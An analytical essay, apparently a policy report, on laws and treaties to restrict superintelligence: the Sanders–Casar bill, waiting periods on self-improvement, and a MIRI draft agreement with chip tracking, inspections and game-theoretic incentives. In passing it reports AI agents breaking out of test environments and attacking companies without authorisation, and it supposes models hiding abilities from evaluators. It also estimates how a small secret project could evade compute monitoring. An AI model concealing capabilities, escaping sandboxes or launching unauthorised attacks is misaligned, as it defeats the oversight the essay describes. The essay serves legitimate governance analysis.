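A law could instead apply to models based on the capabilities they show in tests, so that it covers a small but dangerous model and not a large, harmless one. The Sanders–Casar bill partly takes this approach by banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026) also lists evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursively self-improving.

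Some existing models probably meet this test already. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without authorisation in July, and most chatbots can deceive someone. If a court read the list literally, the law could ban many of today's most advanced models. The sponsors may intend that, since their new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from models. A workable version would need a threshold for each ability, such as a minimum increase in a novice's chance of making a pathogen.

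The greater problem is that nobody can test a model until someone has trained at least part of it, and by then its developer has weights that a thief could steal. Aguirre warns that a company that has spent a fortune on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it. Regulators could test a model at intervals during training, but an ability might appear between two tests.

A developer could avoid the rule by not looking for the forbidden ability. It could also train the model to refuse the test questions while leaving the ability intact, or sell the model just before a last round of training that customers could do themselves. The model might even hide an ability on its own. Regulators can prevent the first problem by running the tests themselves, but the others are much harder to detect.

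### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and very high capability. He would apply lighter rules to systems that lack at least one of these properties. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a very knowledgeable system that only answers questions lacks autonomy. A modest personal assistant may be general and autonomous but too weak to do much harm.

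For systems with all three properties, he proposes strict liability, so a victim would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so the victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. In some cases executives would be personally liable under criminal law. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by making a safety case that its system was weak, narrow, passive or controllable enough. Courts could also order a company to stop training or running a system that endangered the public.

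The test would push developers towards designs such as Bengio's Scientist AI. Lawmakers could also impose the liability quickly, without first creating an agency or agreeing on detailed standards.

However, all three properties are matters of degree, so lawmakers would have to set three thresholds, whereas a compute limit needs only one. A company could also sell a passive system and let its customers add the short loop that turns it into an agent. The test also wouldn't cover a highly intelligent, autonomous AI that only does AI research, because it is narrow, though this may be the most dangerous kind of narrow AI for someone trying to prevent a Singularity. Aguirre separately suggests forbidding systems that can improve themselves autonomously, and his caps on compute would apply whatever a system's design.

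Liability also deters a company only up to the value of what it can lose. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of doing $10,000 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 trillion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion, because it cannot pay more than it has. If the damage included human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Prison sentences help a little with the limit on what a company can pay, but not with extinction. Aguirre accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm. He wants it mainly as a stopgap until regulators can license systems in tiers, with the top tier requiring quantitative safety guarantees before development.

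### Using AI to build its successor

A law could also target recursive self-improvement directly. Self-improvement fits the definition of the Singularity better than any other feature, and a law against it would apply whatever the next model's size or design. Replying to Amodei's September essay, Representative Ro Khanna asked for an outright ban on self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, in a message quoted in The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Casar said his own bill targets the same process, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

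It is hard to decide how much AI assistance the law should forbid. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, so a ban on all AI assistance would stop ordinary programming at every AI company. A ban on only fully automated work would be easy to evade, because a company could pay someone to approve each step without reading it. Lawmakers would have to choose something in between, such as forbidding AI to decide which experiments to run. Inspectors would then need the company's internal records to tell whether a person or an AI made those decisions.

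Amodei proposes a waiting period. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now keeps each newly trained model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. He wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the loop of models helping to build models from accelerating out of control. It would also give people time to study each model before it helps build the next one.

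A wait limits how many times a year a new model can help build its successor. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. If each generation were twice as good at AI research as the last, four generations would still bring a sixteenfold improvement in a year. The wait slows this process a good deal, but it does not limit how much each generation improves on the last.

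It also doesn't limit how often companies finish new models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If each had to wait 90 days, the waits would overlap, so Google's researchers would still receive four new assistants in about five weeks, three months later than without the rule. They could keep using older models in the meantime. A company could also exploit the exemption for safety work, because the same experiment often makes a model both safer and more capable.

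Despite these gaps, a court could apply a waiting period fairly easily. It would need to know when a company finished training a model and when researchers first used it, and both dates should be in the company's logs. Deciding which models "advance the frontier" would be the hard part.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill combines most of these features. It would permanently ban superintelligence, freeze other advanced AI for a time and then license it.

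The freeze would bar developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning any system above the compute threshold, and from deploying any such system they had not yet released. It would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Taken literally, the ban on fine-tuning could prevent a company from correcting a dangerous fault in a model already in use, so it needs an exception for repairs. The freeze could also end before anyone had learned to make AI safe, and a president who disliked it could hurry the department into issuing weak rules.

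*The licences.* Under the bill, companies would submit plans to the department before development and obtain its approval before deployment. The department could inspect models and order a company to change a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Approving plans in advance is the best part of the bill, because the department could act before a dangerous model exists.

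Company decision-makers and individuals who worked for no company could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke certain provisions. Other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its assets and face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution. HK01 reports that the ban on superintelligence also covers possessing or funding it, so investors could face penalties too.

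The sponsors argue that they are only holding companies to their promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which announced the bill on 3 September, notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Some of the companies' own staff agree. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

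Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and also fears superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to an American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the American freeze would not depend on them.

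Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. In November both were still in committee. Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, asked her party to make the pause and the ban a priority from the first day of the new Congress. The sponsors will have to introduce the bills again, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", could veto them, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

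### Whether a court could apply the definitions

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, gave a broad definition. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprinted the narrower summary that accompanied the bill. Josh Hawley's older Senate bill, S. 2938, has a third definition and is also stuck in the legislative process, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Hawley's bill would make developers submit advanced systems for evaluation, and Congress Docket gives its compute threshold as 10^26, ten times that of the House bill.

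| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | An AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so; or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September | An AI that exceeds humans across most domains; or one able to destroy or disempower humanity |
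| Hawley, S. 2938 | An AI that can work autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds humans across most domains, and might modify itself to escape human control |

The first version was too broad. Existing chatbots match most people at translation, programming, examinations and many other tasks, so a prosecutor could have argued that they already counted as superintelligence. Replacing "match or exceed" with "exceeds" and "a broad range" with "most domains" partly fixes this. But the narrower summary also leaves out systems that someone could easily modify. A developer might then stop one round of training before a system met the definition, although the ban on precursor systems could still cover it.

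None of the three versions specifies which humans the AI has to outperform. An AI that outperforms the average adult in most domains may be far below the leading expert in each of them. A court would also need a list of domains before it could decide whether the AI was ahead in most of them.

A judge could fill these gaps fairly easily for a finished system by hearing evidence from tests. Before the system exists, the judge would have to predict what a training run will produce, which developers often get wrong. The part about disempowering humanity would be even harder to apply, because no safe experiment could settle whether an AI is able to do it. A criminal court would probably also ask whether the law gave defendants fair warning. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor normally has to show that the defendant knew of a serious risk and ignored it, which gives executives a reason to avoid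 asking for forecasts.

Because the penalties also cover attempts, a company that announced it was trying to build superintelligence would be easier to prosecute, and companies would quickly stop making such announcements.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in September 2026. It would prohibit developing superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British and American bills to the growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. Sobel's is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government. Such bills seldom become law unless the government supports them or gives them parliamentary time. British judges, like American ones, would have difficulty applying any definition that depends on what a finished system can do.

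Britain's ban on human cloning avoided this difficulty. In 2001 Parliament made it an offence to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilisation. A court could identify that act months before any birth and did not have to decide what makes someone a clone. The equivalent for AI would be to make it an offence to start an unlicensed training run above a certain size, or to let a new model work on its successor too soon. For the same reason, the American bill's freeze and licences would probably prevent more than its ban on superintelligence.

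### Amodei's outline

On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for legislation that would regulate advanced models without banning any kind of AI. Common Dreams (2026) lists its main proposals:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine new models, and the government could block any it considered unsafe.
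3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's.
4. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.
5. Companies would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The outline does not depend on a definition of superintelligence. It comes closest to forbidding full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei calls "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Freedom Bunker describes this as a model building its successor with no human involvement, while Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* describes AI doing so almost entirely on its own. A statute would have to choose between these definitions, because a company could escape a ban based on the first by keeping one person in the process.

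Rules on internal use are a strength because they would cover models that a company never releases. The fifth proposal could be the strictest or the weakest, depending on its thresholds. If they required evidence that no company could yet provide, development would stop until somebody found it, but if companies wrote the thresholds to fit what they already do, the proposal would change nothing.

Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the outline would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. He called the waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The figures for four or six generations a year support his view, unless the agency often used its power to extend the wait.

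Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time. They fear that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval", because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. This is a serious objection to the power to block models if the regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous. Amodei's second proposal could put the burden of proof on either the regulator or the company.

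Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticizes the outline from the other side. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the established laboratories to write the rules and keep out competitors who cannot afford the lawyers. His first complaint applies even more strongly to the Sanders–Casar department, which would have more power, and it also supports numerical limits on compute, because they leave officials less to decide.

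Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, agreed with much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic meant it. He said the company's lobbyists had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. He suggested drafting the strong bill that Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports that bill.

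### Amodei's case against a ban

Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting a halt: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The benefits matter to him personally. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) quotes a September post in which he wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. This is a strong reason not to stop medical research with AI, but it counts more against the American freeze than against a permanent ban on superintelligence. The freeze would delay every large new model, including one that might help find a cure. A ban on superintelligence alone would still allow all AI below that level, and Casar also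 says he hopes for medical breakthroughs from it.

Amodei predicts that people can build AI safely, but his own outline would not let a company proceed based on a prediction. The company would have to pass independent tests and meet the thresholds. If he is right, a ban that ends once developers can show that their systems are safe would delay them only until they can show it. He has a better argument against a permanent ban, such as the one Sanders and Casar propose on superintelligence, because Congress would have to pass another law to lift it even if somebody solved the safety problem.

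The argument about authoritarian states is the hardest to answer for a country acting alone. Amodei estimates that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a two-year American freeze could give up the lead if China kept going. The argument is much weaker against a ban that both countries observe and can check.

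## Enforcing a restriction across companies and countries

A government can enforce a ban on its own companies through inspectors and courts, but it has no such power over a rival government. If the United States and China both agreed to stop, each would want to check that the other had. Their ability to check would depend on how hard it is to hide an illegal project. Whether they would want to agree at all depends largely on how dangerous they think superintelligence is.

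### A draft agreement

The most detailed plan comes from MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of an agreement, with a commentary on each article. The agreement is meant to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using the AI they already have.

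The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. Each member would have to stop its own companies by law, much as the American and British bills would.

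The two countries would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister draft from If Anyone Builds It, instead has a 15-seat council that decides most matters by majority. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected countries. Other governments would probably find this fairer, but the United States and China are less likely to accept a council that could outvote them.

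*Training limits.* Both drafts use the same figures:

| Size of training run, in operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developers must report the run in advance and get it approved |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement, above 10^23 | Banned |

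In the MIRI version, on-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a reportable run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. In the related draft, a run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline.

The ban begins at a tenth of the threshold in the American House bill and a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times the computation the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because algorithms keep improving. The separate limit on further training covers the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Developers have released many of these openly, so nobody can recall them, but an agreement could limit how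 much anyone improves them.

*Locating chips.* The agreement would measure computing power in H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform about 10^15 operations a second. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Members would have 120 days to find these clusters and list every chip in them, then update the list at least every 90 days. They would need permission to move a chip, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

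Companies could keep their large data centres and the chips inside them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as many companies already do with rented computers.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors would also have to cover China's emerging supply chain. Taiwan's disputed status makes joining an agreement awkward, but Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

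### What a violator would need

Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and a secret project achieves 40% of that in practice. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 useful operations. A run of 10^25 operations would therefore take

10^25 / (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 3,200 chips.

The agreement's own limits require far fewer. The last column assumes each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

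| Operations | Chips for a 90-day run | Chips for a one-year run | Power for the 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (the House bill's freeze) | 3,200 | 790 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^24 (ban on new training) | 320 | 79 | 450 kilowatts |
| 10^23 (ban on further training) | 32 | 8 | 45 kilowatts |
| 10^22 (reporting begins) | 3 | 1 | 4.5 kilowatts |

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could find data centres of 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A 90-day training run at the House bill's threshold would need between 1,000 and 10,000 chips. A patient violator could break the agreement's main limit with 79 chips, which use about as much electricity as 90 American homes. Satellites would not detect a site that small, so inspectors would need sales records, informers and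 searches.

The limit on further training is weaker still. Someone could legally keep 16 undeclared chips and use them to pass 10^23 operations in about six months, or in about ten weeks with less precise arithmetic, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic. The same chips would need between two and five years to reach 10^24.

These gaps are less serious because a developer could exceed the limit without building superintelligence. Even a new training run at ten times the ban's threshold would use less computation than outside estimates give for GPT-4. A run of 10^27 operations would need about 320,000 chips for 90 days, which would be hard to hide. Because the limit is low, inspectors can miss small violations as long as they catch large ones, but this margin for error shrinks as algorithms improve.

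### Checking what people do with the chips

Inspectors also have to distinguish permitted work in declared data centres from illegal training. The draft lets them use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and stay on site. Training usually requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slower cables could make large-scale training impractical while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

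Operators could also declare each job, and inspectors could rerun some jobs to see if they got the same results. An illegal run would still be hard to find in a large data centre. At the same speed as before, 100,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, so an illegal run of 10^24 would take up only 0.08% of their time. If inspectors picked equal slices of work at random, they would need to check about 3,800 slices for a 95% chance of finding one from the illegal run. Computers could do most of this checking, but military and intelligence agencies would resist letting foreigners rerun secret jobs, and the draft allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites.

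Chips that report their own use would be less intrusive than physical inspections. Scher and colleagues do not trust existing chips to report accurately if a determined government tries to subvert them, and they expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need physical access.

### Restricted research

Better algorithms would steadily weaken any limit on computation. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a project that now needs 3,200 chips would need about 120 after three years. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

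The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Officials would have to decide whether a new learning algorithm for reading X-rays would also improve general-purpose AI.

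Members would enforce the restriction by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That is few enough to monitor, but they also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI.

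Informers would be most useful against large projects. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 470 members, the number of contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-5, would have less than a 1% chance of staying secret for the year, while a team of ten would have a 90% chance. Projects would be more likely to stay secret in a country that punishes informers' families, so the draft offers protection to relatives as well as informers. The agreement is least likely to catch a small group with a new idea and ordinary computers.

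### Inspections, outsiders and force

Members would use their own spies and satellites and promise not to obstruct each other's. They could also request a *challenge inspection*, a visit to a suspicious site that its owner has not declared. The Executive Council would have to approve each inspection. If its consensus rule applies to these decisions, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, although doing so would itself be a warning sign.

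Countries outside the agreement would struggle to get AI chips or the equipment to make them. They could still rent computing power in monitored data centres at first, but members could cut off that access too. Scher and colleagues hope access to chips will persuade most countries to join, with sanctions for those that refuse.

If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and economic pressure, then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, possibly including sabotage or, at the extreme, an attack on a data centre. Keeping chips in known places makes them easier to disable, which should deter violations. But a threat to attack a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is either not credible or extremely dangerous. The restriction would be much easier to enforce against a small state than against either founder.

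The founders could also leave quickly. A government that seized 100,000 monitored chips could complete a run of 10^25 operations in three days, and one of 10^27 in under ten months. If members destroyed their chips and chip factories instead, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They decided against this because people would no longer be able to use existing AI.

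They also acknowledged that the agreement would end the United States' lead, sacrifice some benefits of better AI, hurt industry and financial markets, expose secrets to inspectors and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse. A secret state project or a new kind of AI that needed few chips could defeat it. They believed the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but expected it to become less effective with delay.

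Some of that deterioration may already have happened. The draft mainly controls training, because in August 2025 existing models did not clearly seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves. If people can now speed up AI research just by using existing models, as Anthropic's figures for Claude suggest, inspectors must also monitor what people ask those models to do, which is much harder and more intrusive than monitoring training.

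### Why countries race or hold back

Suppose the United States and China must each choose between building superintelligence and holding back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. A country that builds alone gets 4 because it dominates the other, which gets 1. If both build, each gets 2.

*If both believe superintelligence is safe:*

| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
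| **United States builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets one more point by building the restricted AI than by refraining, and the same is true for China. Both therefore build and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both refrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises to refrain do not change the payoffs.

Now suppose both believe superintelligence has a 90% chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it, and both give that outcome 0 points. Every payoff that involves building it falls to a tenth of its previous value.

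*If both believe superintelligence is 90% likely to be fatal:*

| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0.1, 0.4 |
| **United States builds** | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Each country now prefers to hold back if the other does, since 3 is better than 0.4. But if the other builds, building too is still slightly better, since 0.2 is more than 0.1. So each wants both to hold back, but needs some assurance that the other will. If they were certain that superintelligence would be fatal, they wouldn't have even this small reason to build.

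Let *r* be the chance that superintelligence is fatal and *p* the chance that the other country holds back. With these payoffs, holding back is better when

*p* > (1 − *r*)/(3*r*).

For restraint to be the better choice at a risk of 90%, a country needs to be only about 4% confident that its rival will also hold back. At a risk of 40%, it needs to be 50% confident. At 25% or below, restraint is not strictly better, however confident the country is. Inspections can provide this confidence, but governments that think the risk is small will not want it.

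The 25% figure depends on how bad a government thinks extinction is. If extinction scores −10 instead of 0, the figure falls to about 7%. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% risk should persuade governments to stop, which is reasonable if they regard extinction as far worse than losing the race. A leader who thinks losing is almost as bad will stop only at a much higher risk. Both governments also have to be persuaded. If China thought the risk was 5% and still scored extinction as 0, it would build regardless of what the United States believed, and fear of extinction alone would not make the United States hold back.

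Good inspections can sometimes make up for a lack of fear. Suppose, in the first table, that when one country is caught cheating, the other starts building in time to erase its advantage, and both end up with 2. If the chance of being caught is *d*, cheating is worth 4 − 2*d* on average, which is less than 3 when *d* is above one half. This works only if the warning comes early enough for the other country to respond, and a three-day breakout would leave very little time.

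### The case for a treaty and the objections to it

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, co-wrote MAGIC, a 2023 proposal for a single international body to do all advanced AI development while member states forbid everyone else to do it. This would keep the benefits of research without a race, but it would still produce the powerful AI that MIRI wants to postpone. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares the danger of superintelligence to that of nuclear war and thinks only international cooperation can prevent a reckless race.

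*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Bengio co-wrote with many others, argues that governments can regulate computing power more easily than data or algorithms because they can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because a few companies control the supply. It also warns that careless regulation could harm privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power.

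Opponents reply that countries will cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. But that treaty had no inspectors, while MIRI's draft provides for many and leaves a margin for the small violations they are likely to miss. This is a good answer to the objection for the first few years, while dangerous projects still need thousands of chips. After that, the answer depends on the draft's ban on research, which is the hardest part to enforce.

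A treaty would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. The draft reduces this loss by letting them keep existing models and by making exceptions for specialised ones. If members waited longer to sign, they would keep stronger models and more of these benefits, but those models would also be more useful to a violator.

People who fear concentrated power have reason to dislike a council of two governments that decides who may own chips and which subjects researchers may study. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence, with few ways to remove them. That is a reason to prefer the agreement if superintelligence is coming soon and its builders can control it, but for someone who thinks it is a century away, the council is the more immediate danger. A broader council would help, but it would make decisions more slowly.

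Kurzweil also feared surveillance. With the threshold at 16 H100s, the chip rules would mainly affect companies, which already accept government inspectors in nuclear power stations and slaughterhouses. Monitoring researchers is more troubling, especially when foreign officials conduct the interviews, even if someone from the researcher's own government may sit in. But closely monitoring a few thousand specialists is meant to avoid the need to monitor everyone else. Scher and colleagues expect that, without the restrictions on research, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable.

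Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks the discussion is premature. In 2023 he compared it to asking in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later learned to make jets extremely reliable, which a ban in 1930 would have prevented, but they learned partly from crashes. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, killing 56 people, Britain grounded the fleet until investigators found the cause. An uncontrolled superintelligence might kill everyone, and any survivors might not be able to shut it down. LeCun's comparison is persuasive if AI fails in small ways before it fails in large ones, and if people can still switch it off. It has become less apt since 2023, because AI agents have broken out of their test environments and attacked real companies.

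### Nuclear and chemical arms control

Rival countries have agreed to intrusive inspections before. The Soviet Union and the United States carried out hundreds of them in the first few years of START I, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 nuclear facilities using more than 1,400 cameras. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production facilities and have destroyed most of them under supervision.

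Governments have also limited bans to what they could detect. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. The 16-chip threshold is a similar compromise. Scher and colleagues might have preferred a lower threshold, but they expect one to be increasingly hard to enforce.

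Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons have worked only partly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its forces had carried out further chemical attacks. The world survived these failures, but if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI agreement would have to keep even the first one from being built, a standard no arms control treaty has had to meet.

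AI is also harder to control physically than nuclear or chemical weapons. Anyone can copy a stolen model in the time it takes to transfer the file, while every nuclear bomb needs its own enriched uranium or plutonium. An illegal training run is harder to detect than a nuclear test, which shakes the ground, or a chemical weapon, which leaves traces, because from the outside it looks like any other large computing job. Governments would also have to ask some of the world's most valuable companies to stop improving their main product, whereas they gave up little profit when they abolished nerve gas.

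AI is in one respect easier to restrict than nuclear weapons, because controlling chip production gradually limits everyone's supply. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and a chip lasts only a few years in normal use, whereas plutonium from the 1950s still works.

### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI accidents, but not about limits on AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the name does not mean that the two countries plan to discuss superintelligence in particular. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both countries' versions of the announcement.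 The Chinese version calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and both versions promise a channel for reporting AI incidents.

That channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

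Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went slightly further, saying on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). MIRI's agreement also begins with transparency, and shared tests would be a useful first step towards it because inspectors from both countries would eventually have to agree on what they were measuring.

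Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. An army could also comply while racing to build superintelligence, as long as a person still gave the orders.

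Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China objected. Bessent argued that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. MIRI's plan would use the same tools against non-members, but the United States is already using them against China, the country whose cooperation the plan most needs. These controls give American officials practice in tracking chips, but they also give China a reason to build its own supply chain, which would be harder for outsiders to monitor.

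Wider diplomacy has produced less. Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council on 23 September that AI could endanger everyone, the Associated Press reported. The Council can impose binding sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them. Trump has since called superintelligence "almost completely good" and said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of it, according to VOA. The first payoff table describes a leader who believes that, and in it better inspections help only if they catch a cheat in time. Ammann's doubts about a timely consensus on gatekeepers look well founded.

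At home, Trump has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It could still help if auditors find problems early and the companies act on them. But a company that thinks its rivals are ignoring the accord still has the same reason to race, and the accord does not apply to Chinese companies.

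Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that tariffs and the trade truce are the main unresolved issues.

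## Deciding when to lift the restriction

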